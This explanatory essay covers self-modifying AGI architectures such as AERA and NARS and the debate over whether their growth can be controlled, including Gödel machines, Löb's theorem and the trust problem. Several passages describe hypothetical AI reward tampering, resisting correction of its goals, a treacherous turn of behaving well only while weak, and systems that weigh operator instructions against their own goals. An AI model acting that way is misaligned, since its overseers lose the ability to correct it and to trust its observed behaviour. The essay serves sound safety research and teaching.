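# How Builders of Self-Modifying AGI Systems Argue That Growth Can Be Controlled

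## Self-modifying systems and what it means to control them

A self-modifying AI system is a program that changes itself while it runs. It may revise its knowledge, write new procedures for acting, adopt new goals or alter the way it learns. Since 2008 a small research community has met each year at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Wang and Goertzel (2012), in *What Is the Matter Here?*, apply that term to work on intelligence as a general-purpose capability. Several members of this community design systems that start small and keep growing for years after they leave the laboratory, and argue that people can bound and steer this growth. Researchers in mainstream AI alignment, the field concerned with making advanced AI do what people intend, have generally wanted stronger guarantees before a system rewrites itself. Much of the disagreement is about what control can mean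 when the system has written most of its mature program itself.

### What changes in a growing system

Developers train the language models behind most current AI products by adjusting their parameters, the numbers that determine a model's output, and normally freeze those parameters at release. In use, the model can take in new documents, and the software around it can store notes, but the parameters stay the same until the developer trains another version. Testers can therefore examine the same parameters that customers will use, whereas a system that rewrites itself in use will soon differ from the version they tested.

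Suppose a manufacturer sells a household robot with a few skills and one standing rule, never to block an exit. Over ten years the robot learns skills that nobody at the factory programmed: carrying laundry, rearranging furniture for guests and helping a resident who has grown frail.

Four things may change in the robot. Its knowledge changes when it finds that the back door jams in wet weather. Its procedures change when it starts putting chairs in the hall to clear the dining room faster. Its goals change when it is told to keep the house ready for visitors and derives the subgoal of keeping spare chairs near the front door. Its learning mechanism changes if it alters how much evidence it needs before it drops an old belief. Any of these changes can affect the exit rule. New knowledge can change which openings the robot classes as exits, a new procedure can put a chair in front of one,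 and a subgoal can directly conflict with the rule. A change to the learning mechanism is harder to trace because its effects appear only in what the robot learns later.

Self-modification is any change that a running system makes to its own knowledge, procedures, goals or code. Recursive self-improvement is the narrower case in which the change also makes the system better at making further changes. A robot that learns to fold towels has modified itself. If it finds a way to learn any household task from fewer demonstrations, it has improved itself recursively.

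The AGI community also has a stricter notion, self-programming. *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012) defines it as a system producing programs on principles its designers supplied and working out the details itself from experience. Tuning a parameter inside an existing program does not qualify because it does not compose a new program out of actions, so the definition excludes a good deal of ordinary machine learning. The paper grades self-programming by depth. A level-one system composes programs from a fixed stock of primitive actions, as when a robot combines grasping, lifting and rolling to move a chair. A level-two system can add new primitives to the stock. A level-three system can change the principles by which it composes programs or adds primitives, which may mean replacing programs that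 the designers installed.

They acknowledge that more levels make a system more flexible but also less stable and harder to analyse, and that a program that can rewrite itself has more ways to go wrong than a conventional one. They accept these risks because, they argue, hand-written software cannot cover the range of tasks a general intelligence would meet, and it too fails unpredictably once its surroundings change. They argue from principle, giving no failure rates for either approach, and compare self-programming mainly with programming by hand. Large trained models have since learned to handle a wide range of tasks without either method, using parameters that stay fixed in use, so the need for self-programming is less obvious than it looked in 2012.

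Growth of this kind starts from a seed, the small set of initial code, knowledge and goals that the designers write. The robot's seed would contain basic movement and perception, some learning routines, the owner's standing instructions and the exit rule. Thórisson and colleagues expect a successful system to end up with several hundred times more self-written code than its designers gave it, so an inspector who read the whole seed would have read well under one per cent of the mature program.

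### The AGI-conference community

Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in February 2026, traces the community to mainstream AI's failure to build general-purpose machines. During the 1970s and 1980s, mainstream researchers gave up on that goal as too hard and turned to specific problems. Those who still wanted to pursue it needed a new name for it. In about 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he asked friends for alternatives and that Shane Legg, a former employee, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Some years later, Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article.

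Around 40 researchers attended a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. Goertzel (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence 2008 Conference*, then announced a larger and more formal meeting in Memphis, and the organisers accepted 49 papers for it. A journal followed in 2009. The AGI Conference now reports more than 500 participants a year, including those online. The AGI Society, which runs the conference, scheduled the nineteenth meeting for San Francisco in July 2026.

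Three lines of work matter most for control. Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and their partners around Reykjavik University developed AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, and build limits into the architecture itself. Pei Wang of Temple University develops NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, and looks to education to shape what it becomes. Goertzel has led a succession of designs and has proposed giving such systems goals about how their goals may change. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces these designs from Webmind in the late 1990s to the Novamente engine (Wang was on that team), then to OpenCog, which the developers partly released as open source in 2008, and now to Hyperon, a rewrite of OpenCog almost from scratch. Hyperon keeps knowledge and programs in a single network, the Atomspace. A program in its language, MeTTa, is a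 piece of this network that can rewrite other pieces, so Hyperon can modify itself from the start.

The community differs from the large AI companies partly in what it believes. Goertzel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no architecture centred on large language models would reach human-level AGI. Wang objects to treating "AGI" and "language model" as synonyms, and many of his colleagues think mainstream AI has been heading in the wrong direction, however far it gets. That view has become harder to defend as language models have advanced since 2023. But the argument about control does not depend on it, because engineers could let any kind of system keep changing itself in use. The community also differs in attitude. Wang says most AGI researchers expect their work to benefit humanity, and he concludes that the unsolved safety problems are a reason to speed up research.

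### Insufficient knowledge and resources

These designs differ from ordinary software mainly in the working conditions they assume. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working "with insufficient knowledge and resources". He divides this condition into three requirements. The system is finite, with roughly constant speed and memory. It works in real time, so tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer loses value. It is also open, meaning nobody restricts the content of what it may be told or asked to do, even when new information contradicts its beliefs or a task exceeds its skills.

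"Insufficient" is a stronger word than "limited". Every computer has limited memory, but Wang points out in the online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* that an ordinary program only attempts goals for which it has enough. A payroll program, for example, only handles payroll. The household robot, however, can face tasks for which it lacks time or knowledge. If a resident collapses in the hall while the chairs are standing there, the robot has to act within seconds, using whatever it knows about chairs, doors and ambulances.

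The system cannot behave optimally under these conditions. Later observations may contradict any prediction, however much past experience supports it, and Wang rules out even a probabilistic guarantee. The system must also leave some possibilities unexamined for lack of time, including ones already identified as relevant, so it may miss a better solution. It can therefore be rational only in a relative sense, by doing the best that its available knowledge and resources allow.

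Full predictability is also lost, because the system's behavior depends on everything it has encountered so far. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) adopt Wang's assumption and make this point explicitly in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, the main technical report on AERA. Their system will probably act differently the second time it faces the same situation, since it may have learned something in between. They promise a best effort and restrict the architecture to missions that do not require strict determinism. They still expect the system to reach its goals reliably under its constraints, even as its methods keep changing.

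Wang's definition of adaptation has the uncomfortable consequence that a robot can adapt properly and still break its rule. He judges whether an adjustment is adaptive by the experience that led to it, and accepts that it may make matters worse. Suppose nobody has used the cellar hatch in nine years, so the robot concludes that it is not an exit and stores boxes on it. The robot has adapted to its experience, but if there is a fire, it will have broken its rule by blocking an exit.

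It seems that no amount of evidence can certify a prediction about an unrestricted future, but this does not mean designers can guarantee nothing about the system. A lock that prevents a program from editing one block of its code, or a mechanical stop that keeps the robot's base out of a doorway, does not depend on a forecast of what the household will do next. Current work on NARS leaves room for this distinction. In *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026), the assumption rules out permanent axioms for object-level knowledge, so everything the system holds about its world must stay open to revision. Whether the machinery that does the revising must also be open to revision is a separate question.

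NARS and AERA both rest on this assumption, and Thórisson's *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020) builds its account of intelligence on Wang's. Not everyone in the field accepts it. Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose theoretical agent AIXI has unlimited computing power, called resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Wang replies that systems with limits differ in kind from systems without them, and need not approach them as their resources grow. The choice of definition matters little for control, because a robot in a real house is short of time and knowledge under either one.

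### Limits, redirection and foresight

In control theory, a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. A household robot doesn't need to be able to reach every possible state. The exit rule requires only that a system stay out of bad states, and controllability doesn't guarantee that.

Writers on AI use "control" more loosely. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) defines it as one system's ability to influence another so as to bring about the states the first system wants. The paper warns that this does not ensure safety, since people often want unsafe things. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) distinguishes four types of control, using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car. When the passenger tells the car to stop, a car under explicit control stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under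 implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the car does not need an order, and it stops at a gym because it calculates that a workout would do the passenger good. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) still uses this scheme, reserving "loss of control" for failures of the implicit and aligned types.

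All four describe how a machine responds to people at a given moment. For a growing system, it also matters whether the response will be the same after years of change. Controllability in this wider sense is how far people can keep a system within limits, redirect it, and foresee how it will develop. A design may do well on one of these and badly on another.

The first question, about limits, is whether the robot will keep every exit clear for ten years. The answer depends on goal stability, which means that a system's top-level goals stay the same, in wording and in effect, while the rest of it changes. The wording is easier to preserve than the effect. The text of the exit rule can stay unchanged in memory while the robot's idea of an exit narrows to the doors that people use every day.

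Redirection is about whether outsiders can change the system's goals, for instance when the family adds a second rule or withdraws an old task. Nivel and colleagues call their system endogenous, meaning that its behaviour results solely from its own operation and goals. Outside operators cannot control it directly. They can only give it indirect instruction, which it weighs against what it already knows, much as a person would. A robot built this way might follow its original rule faithfully and still resist the second one.

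As for foresight, the owner would like to know which skills and subgoals the robot will have in its eighth year. Thórisson and colleagues say that in some approaches, such as NARS and Nivel's earlier system Ikon Flux, derived goals may become logically independent of the goals they came from, and learning may never settle. The robot might, for example, keep spare chairs by the front door after the visitors they were for have stopped coming.

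*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda from the alignment side, makes a similar division, treating comprehension, instruction and control as separate human capabilities. It uses "control" to mean the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction have failed, for example by shutting the system down. Limits on a system can therefore also come from outside it, from whoever can shut it down.

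The builders of these systems usually describe them as "bounded" and seldom speak of controllability. Thórisson's *Selected Publications & Presentations* include "Bounded Seed-AGI" and "Anytime Bounded Rationality", and the AERA project promises on its website recursive self-improvement "within the boundaries imposed by its designers". The word covers two kinds of limit that are easy to confuse, and Nivel and colleagues count both as bounds on their system's autonomy. Designers choose the first kind to restrain the system. It includes the system's mission, with its constraints, and the parts of the architecture that the system may never rewrite. The second kind is limited computing power, time, memory and knowledge, which every physical machine has whether or not its designers want it. Too little memory will slow a robot's learning, but it may also make the robot forget a hazard such as a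 cellar hatch.

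## Why alignment researchers wanted guarantees before self-modification

The strictest limit proposed for a self-modifying system forbids every change until the system has proved that the change is good. Early alignment theorists started from this idea because they were thinking about long chains of changes. Suppose the household robot rewrites itself ten thousand times, and each rewrite independently has a one in ten thousand chance of damaging the exit rule. The rule then has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Testers would struggle to show that the risk of a single rewrite is even that low, whereas a valid proof holds for every case it covers.

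### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) worked this idea out for a theoretical design. A Gödel machine starts with two programs running side by side. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, deals with the outside world, while a proof searcher looks for proofs that a rewrite would be worth making. Every proof starts from axioms that the designers supply, which describe the hardware, the initial software, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The utility function scores the machine's prospects, typically as the total expected reward over its remaining lifetime, and takes into account the computing resources used.

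The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. It works in rounds, doubling the time limit each round and typically giving shorter programs a larger share of the time. The programs can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what the machine observes in its own memory, so they cannot add an invalid step. They can also write a candidate replacement for the machine's software, called the *switchprog*.

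Before the machine runs a switchprog, it must prove the target theorem, which states that setting a single bit called the *switchbit* to 1 and running the switchprog from a stated moment has higher utility than leaving the bit at 0 and continuing the search. If the machine proves this before the stated moment passes, a checking routine sets the bit to 1 and starts the switchprog, which may then overwrite all the software, including the proof searcher.

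Leaving the bit at 0 means continuing to search, which may turn up something better. The target theorem therefore compares the candidate rewrite with every alternative the machine might find later, and Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal. The machine does not have to calculate either utility exactly. It may be easy to prove, for example, that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the small effort of installing the change.

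"Optimal" here means optimal relative to the axioms and utility function the designers wrote. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent and takes the utility function as given. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, a valid proof can lead the machine to make a bad rewrite. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will find any rewrite. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. With limited time and memory, it will ignore many more. Schmidhuber replies that where no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. That reply seems too hasty, since engineers routinely improve programs by trying out changes, and the builders of AERA rely on the same kind of evidence.

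Schmidhuber explains why he preferred proofs to trials in a companion paper, *Gödel Machines: Towards a Technical Justification of Consciousness*. The obvious way to test how much reward a behaviour brings over a lifetime is to spend the lifetime on it. The machine could test only one behaviour this way, because "afterwards life would be over". Checking a proof about the outcome takes much less time. Schmidhuber's earlier learners kept a self-modification only if rewards came faster after it, and otherwise undid it. He regarded the Gödel machine as much more powerful in theory than these learners.

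### Löb's theorem and the trust problem

A system that grows by proof must be able to approve a successor that will itself approve changes by proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* that the straightforward way to do this fails. They worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that led much of the early theoretical work on AI alignment. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of a very similar agent with similar goals, which approves another, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

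*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent whose possible actions include rewriting itself. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that nobody fully trusts. The component suggests another action and supplies a proof, in some formal system T, that this action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the suggested action only if the proof is valid.

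The household robot now considers turning itself into a smarter robot with the same verifier and the same T. It cannot predict everything the new robot will do, because if it could, it would already be as smart. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle in a later paper, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015). The robot therefore has to reason in general terms. Its successor will depart from the fallback only when it has a proof in T that doing so is at least as good. If T proves this, then it is true. So whatever the successor does will be at least as good as the fallback.

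The robot can confirm the first of these statements by reading the successor's code. The second is harder to confirm. To use it in a proof, the robot needs T to prove, for every statement φ, "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true". A mathematician who trusts T would accept this, but Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T can prove such a sentence about φ only if T already proves φ.

1. Formal systems allow self-reference, so there is a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then φ".
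2. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves "if T proves L, then φ". Since T can check its own proofs, it proves that it proves L. Putting these together, T proves φ. All this reasoning can take place inside T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
3. Add the trust assumption, "if T proves φ, then φ". Together with step 2, it gives "if T proves L, then φ".
4. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
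5. T can therefore prove that it proves L, and by step 3 it proves φ.

The robot needs the trust assumption for every φ, and Löb's theorem then implies that T proves every φ, including that 0 equals 1 and that the worst available action is at least as good as any other. T is then inconsistent, so a proof in T gives no reason to believe a statement. A consistent agent can therefore fully trust only successors that reason in a weaker system, and those can fully trust only successors that reason in a still weaker one.

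The robot cannot approve even a plainly harmless rewrite that leaves its verifier unchanged. This is a different problem from Gödel's unprovable truths, where a designer might happily give up a few good changes because nobody can prove they are safe.

Fallenstein and Soares also show what goes wrong if designers simply add the trust assumption. In their example, an agent's only goal is to press a button, no matter when. It reasons that if it waits, it will be in the same position at the next step, where it will either press the button or have a good argument that it will press it later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that reasons in ordinary mathematics cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button at once. The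 obstacle that blocks harmless rewrites therefore also blocks this mistake, and a good remedy has to permit the rewrites without permitting endless delay.

Gödel machines have the same problem. A Gödel machine cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent, so it cannot prove that a successor using them is consistent either. If the axioms are inconsistent, the unchanged machine could "prove" anything and might even stumble on the best possible plan. Because the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that a rewrite is strictly better than no rewrite. Schmidhuber's theorem still holds, because it covers only the rewrites that the machine makes, but there may be very few of them.

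The same difficulty arises outside formal proofs, in the standard logics of knowledge and belief that game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents. These logics become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines this problem and offers two replacement logics that avoid it.

### Partial remedies

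One remedy is to start with a strong formal system and have each successor use a weaker one. Let T0 be the standard axioms of set theory. T1 adds the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same assumption about T1, and so on. A robot that starts with T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites the robot reaches T0, and this method cannot justify another rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares do not find this very satisfactory, and it would be of little use to a robot that has to keep learning for ten years.

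Fallenstein had found a more promising remedy in 2013, an endless sequence of sound formal systems in which each can prove the next one sound, but only for statements that some checkable condition holds at every time. One such statement is that the AI has not destroyed the world by time *t*, for every *t*. The exit rule also fits if the robot has a computable model of the house that settles whether an exit is clear at each moment. "The button will eventually be pressed" does not fit, because no finite wait can refute it. With this remedy the robot could justify any number of rewrites while provably keeping the exit rule. But the proof would cover only exits as the model defines them, so it would not help if the definition left out the cellar hatch.

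Later researchers have tried to avoid Löb's theorem by replacing proof with probability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self given the chance. They study updateless decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

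Their first result concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. Every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If the world rewards only behaviour, the counterpart is just as good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But because this agent decides everything in one enormous calculation, no earlier self has to trust a later one that it cannot predict. Demski and colleagues therefore turn to an agent that makes one decision at a time. To get a similar result, they have to assume that its separate decisions already fit together, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They also try weaker assumptions, but describe their theorems as sketches that are far from giving practical advice.

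Probabilistic reasoning does not remove every difficulty of this kind. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system, which Paul Christiano and others designed to get around Löb's theorem, had almost the same problem with the procrastination paradox as proof-based systems.

### Faulty goals and resistance to correction

Even if someone solved the trust problem, so that the robot could prove that each successor would pursue its goals at least as well as before, the outcome would still depend on the goals. Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine cannot replace its utility function with a bogus one that promises easy rewards, because it would first have to prove that the replacement is useful according to its present utility function. This requirement protects a faulty goal from repair just as it protects a good one from corruption.

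Improvement can also make a fault worse. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits both read 1. If a robot's designers connect those bits to a camera that detects clear exits, the robot earns the reward however it makes both bits read 1, even by taping a photograph of an empty doorway over the lens. A simple robot would probably never discover this. After a thousand improvements it might, even if the proof behind each one was valid.

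The family would then want to change the reward rule. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable goal-seeking system would tend to protect its goals from such changes. Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Whatever an agent ultimately wants, it can usually get more of it by staying in operation, keeping its present goal and acquiring resources and skills. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same means. Even without fearing death or disliking the family, the robot would resist their change if it predicted that under the new rule it would stop taping photographs over lenses, and so earn less by its present rule.

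In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designed along the lines of the brain, argues that instrumental convergence comes from preferences about the future state of the world. Preferences about the distant future matter most, because only then do investments in power and safety have time to pay off. He doesn't think developers can avoid the problem by leaving such preferences out, because the resulting AI would achieve little and would lose out to a competitor's. But he also rejects the assumption that a powerful AI must have no other kind of preference, since humans have a mixture and machines might too.

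Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, disputes the theorems that some researchers have offered as evidence that artificial agents will seek power. The informal argument for power-seeking still needs some reason to expect a particular design to have long-range goals and pursue them hard, though it doesn't need a theorem about most possible agents. A robot that puts chairs away when asked has much less to gain from resisting correction than one that tries to maximise the number of tidy rooms over ten years.

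Bostrom also worried that an AI's good behaviour while it is weak would be poor evidence of how it would behave later. An AI with bad goals may act just like one with good goals to avoid being corrected or switched off, then stop once people can no longer do either, which he called the treacherous turn.

Something similar can happen without any strategy by the machine. A young robot that is too weak to move a wardrobe will never block an exit with one, even if it hasn't learned to keep exits clear. Its owners might watch it for five years without seeing a violation, then discover the gap in its understanding once it is strong enough to move the wardrobe. Both cases are a problem for a design that starts small under close supervision and becomes powerful later. Developers can look for the strategic case by checking whether a system behaves differently when it seems to be under test.

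### Learning without an end

Byrnes argues that nobody knows what reward function to give a brain-like AGI so that the finished system would care whether people live or die. This worry has little to do with formal proof. He takes the brain to be a large learning system, mainly the cortex, that starts nearly from scratch and gets its motivation from older structures, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. These structures supply a reward function, under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. He holds that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from this function. In an AGI built on this plan, programmers could write any reward function they liked into the source code.

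Continual learning makes the problem harder, because the system's desires and its picture of the world would keep changing after release. Some researchers hope to handle this with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Byrnes supports that work but doubts it would be enough on its own. People might never understand some of the system's knowledge, such as the thousands of unspoken habits that make a good salesperson. Even if careful study could explain one item, there would be millions to explain. The developers would have to keep stopping the system to examine what had changed, while a less careful company would let its system run uninterrupted.

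Today's language models usually follow instructions sensibly, but Byrnes denies that this would carry over to a brain-like AGI. In his account, language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text, while a brain-like AGI would find its own ways to earn reward, including ones that exploit a badly written rule. The difference is less sharp than he makes it, because developers now also train language models heavily by reinforcement, rewarding them for success. If the models still follow instructions sensibly as that kind of training grows, his argument becomes somewhat weaker, though the difficulty with continual learning would remain.

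Byrnes's point about inspection applies directly to AERA and NARS, since both keep revising what they know for as long as they run. His argument about what to write in the reward function applies to them only by analogy, because they are not brain-like in his sense and neither is built around a single reward function.

Worley makes a more general case in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, using a distinction from control theory. An open-loop system carries out a plan without taking the results into account, while a closed-loop system uses the results to adjust what it does. An open-loop paperclip machine will not improve until a person intervenes, and that person can also consider whether the improvement is desirable. A closed-loop machine can improve without anyone making that judgement. Worley therefore favours restrictions on AI that can change its own behaviour without a training process that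 includes a human. He guesses, without a calculation, that a moratorium might make people 20 per cent safer.

He lists several problems with his own proposal. No real system is completely open-loop, and connecting two open-loop systems can form a closed loop. Stored notes can close the loop even for a language model with fixed parameters. A closed-loop system might also pass for an open-loop one until it is too capable to control, which brings back the worry that a system may behave well only while it is weak.

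One reader replied that factories have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s. Engineers keep these systems safe by limiting how far, how fast and in which direction each variable may move. This is a strong objection to banning all feedback, and it resembles what the AGI-conference community proposes. But the engineers of a chemical plant know in advance which variables the controller can change. A self-programming system may add new variables, and engineers cannot set limits on those in advance.

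### From whole-agent proofs to partial ones

Most alignment researchers today train large models towards the behaviour they want, test them, study their internal workings and monitor them in use, rather than trying to prove anything about a whole agent. Even in 2015, MIRI thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defended proof-based models as the best available way to study the problem. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) find in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that builders of practical self-improving systems have also given up Gödel-machine proofs in favour of statistical checks, such as scores on outside benchmarks.

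A commenter on the 2013 announcement of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* objected that almost any learning is a kind of self-modification, and that MIRI separated the two too sharply. The objection has force for the household robot. When the robot stops counting the cellar hatch as an exit, its code stays the same, so a verifier that inspected every proposed code change would miss the mistake. To catch it, the designers would have to verify ordinary learning too, and then the robot could hardly learn anything in time to use it.

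Theorists have found general limits on checking self-modifying systems from outside. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers a supervisor that certifies an AI and can also modify itself. No general procedure can decide whether such a supervisor will still certify correctly after its next change, and adding a second supervisor to watch the first only raises the same question about the second. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies a related case, in which an agent must verify a proposed modification before making it.

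Results of this kind rule out a method that works for every possible system, but designers may still be able to build a particular system that is easy to check. Schmidhuber had answered similar objections in much the same way, noting that his machine needs to find only some provable improvements and can ignore the rest.

The worries that did not depend on proofs have lasted better. Demski and colleagues still think it necessary to ensure that a capable AI has no motive to remove its safeguards, whether by rewriting itself or manipulating people. They also want it to be corrigible, meaning that it does not interfere when people try to modify it or shut it down. Byrnes still regards goals, correction and continual learning as open technical problems. Both are writing about future systems more independent than most current ones, so their arguments give reasons for caution but no estimate of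 how likely the failures are.

Proof may still be useful in a smaller role. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* argues that progress in language models and program verification makes it worth requiring self-modifications to carry proofs again, so that particular properties of a system hold through every change. Better proof-finding will not remove Löb's obstacle, which depends on what T can prove, not on how fast anyone can search. But designers can avoid some of the difficulty by requiring less trust in the successor. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite, since locked code stays the same however the machine later reasons.

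## AERA: limits built into the architecture

AERA's designers lock part of the system's code and leave the rest open to change. They want to build controllers that can run robots, cars, power grids and other machinery for long periods and learn new methods without their makers' help. Nivel and colleagues argue that a controller can safely have this freedom within the limits set by its mission, the fixed parts of its architecture, and its finite resources and knowledge.

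### Three bounds

The mission is the set of goals and constraints that the designers supply. A top-level goal is called a drive, and a drive can also be a constraint, meaning a state to avoid. The household robot might have one drive to keep the house ready for visitors and another to keep the exits clear. The designers write the drives into the seed, and the software puts them back into memory at regular intervals, so the system is always under pressure to satisfy them.

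Many drives, such as Nivel and colleagues' example "keep operating successfully", describe something that no sensor can detect. The designers therefore also write a few top-level models by hand, each connecting something observable with the success or failure of a drive. For the robot, one model might connect an object in a doorway with failure of the exit drive. The rule's meaning depends largely on this model, so if the model omits the cellar hatch, the rule will not apply to the hatch, however well the architecture protects the drive.

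The second bound is the architecture, which has two main parts. The memory holds everything the system knows, including thousands of small programs in a mature system. The executive runs these programs, decides their order, creates new ones and deletes those that fail. Learning changes the contents of the memory but not the executive's algorithms. The robot can therefore discard everything it believes about doors, but it cannot change the procedure that decides when a belief has failed. Nivel and colleagues also bar the system from rewriting how it manages its motivations, because a system that could do so might escape its designers' constraints.

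Some of these limits are adjustable. A learned program can issue internal commands to the executive in the same way that it issues commands to a motor. When the system has too much to do, it can raise the standard that programs must meet to stay active. It can also lower the priority of some drives, which delays or cancels the goals derived from them. A second AERA system that supervises the first can do the same. A drive can therefore lose priority even though its wording stays the same. During a crowded party, an overloaded robot might give less priority to the exit rule when it matters most, unless the designers exempt that drive.

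The third bound is scarcity of computing power, time, memory, inputs and knowledge. Scarcity makes the system concentrate on its most valuable goals, and when resources are plentiful it spends more effort on speculative reasoning. This bound weakens as the system learns, and would weaken further if the owner bought faster hardware. Nivel and colleagues also plan for AERA to compile chains of reliable programs into faster machine code, so a successful system would partly remove the bound on its own.

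### Facts and models

AERA stores what it observes as facts. A fact has content, a likelihood between 0 and 1, and a time interval, measured in microseconds, during which the system treats it as true. A robot running AERA might record that the back door is closed, with likelihood 0.95, for the next two seconds. A counter-fact records that the system did not observe something. Predictions and goals use the same format to describe expected and desired states.

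A model is a small program that links two patterns, the left-hand one being the presumed cause of the right-hand one. The left-hand pattern might be "the robot presses the handle of a door" and the right-hand pattern "that door is open one second later". When an observation matches the left-hand pattern, the model predicts the right-hand one. When a goal matches the right-hand pattern, the model produces the left-hand one as a subgoal.

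Models form chains when the output of one matches a pattern in another. Goals pass down the chain from the drives until they reach a command that a motor can carry out, while observations pass up the chain as predictions. Each model also contains equations that calculate quantities, such as when the door will be open. In the 2013 system, the learned equations were all linear (y = ax + b), though the system could approximate more complicated functions by applying them repeatedly.

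AERA's designers keep its models small so that adding or removing one has little effect on the rest of the system. AERA has no separate module for learning or planning. A skill such as carrying laundry consists of many models that other skills can share.

Models can also regulate one another. Whenever a model makes a prediction, the executive records that event as a new observation, so the system can learn about its own reasoning in the same way it learns about doors. For example, it may learn a second model that predicts the door-handle model will fail in the rain. Nivel and colleagues call this second model a negative pre-condition, and a model that predicts another's success a positive pre-condition. Before letting a model with pre-conditions act, the executive compares the most likely reason to expect success with the most likely reason to expect failure.

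### One model from creation to deletion

Suppose the robot adopts the goal of getting the back door open but has no model of how to do it. The executive immediately creates a program called a targeted pattern extractor, which collects observations until the goal's deadline. The extractor favours observations that are already useful to existing models, but accepts some others if there is time to process them.

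The robot then happens to rest a laundry basket on the door handle, and the door opens. The extractor continues only if no existing model predicted this, since otherwise there would be nothing to explain. None did, so it removes the observations that other models have already used and puts the rest in order of time. This leaves two observations, pressure on the handle and a kettle switching off. The extractor builds a candidate model from each, on the principle that "time precedence indicates causality". It also replaces particular values with variables, so that the model can apply to other doors. Nivel and colleagues say this process is much closer to guessing than to proving.

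The robot now has one model in which pressing the handle opens the door and another in which the kettle does. Each time either model makes a prediction, a monitor waits for the predicted event. If no evidence of it has appeared by the deadline, the monitor records a failure. The executive then updates the model's reliability:

reliability = e⁺ / (e + 1)

Here e⁺ is the number of correct predictions and e is the number of predictions with a recorded outcome. The success rate alone, e⁺/e, would give a perfect score to a model whose only prediction was correct. Adding 1 to the denominator lowers the score most for models with little experience. If the event that prompted a model counts as its first success, the model starts with a reliability of 1/2. After nine successes in nine attempts, its reliability is 0.9.

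The executive uses two thresholds to deal with a model whose reliability falls. If reliability drops below the first, the executive phases the model out, which means the model still makes predictions but other active models cannot use them. Monitors keep checking these predictions, so the model can become active again if its reliability recovers. If reliability drops below the second, lower threshold, the executive deletes the model and the programs that managed its predictions. Suppose the designers set the thresholds at 0.4 and 0.2. The next time the kettle switches off and the door stays shut, the kettle model's reliability falls to 1/3 and the executive phases it out. After four failures, its reliability is 1/6 and the executive deletes it.

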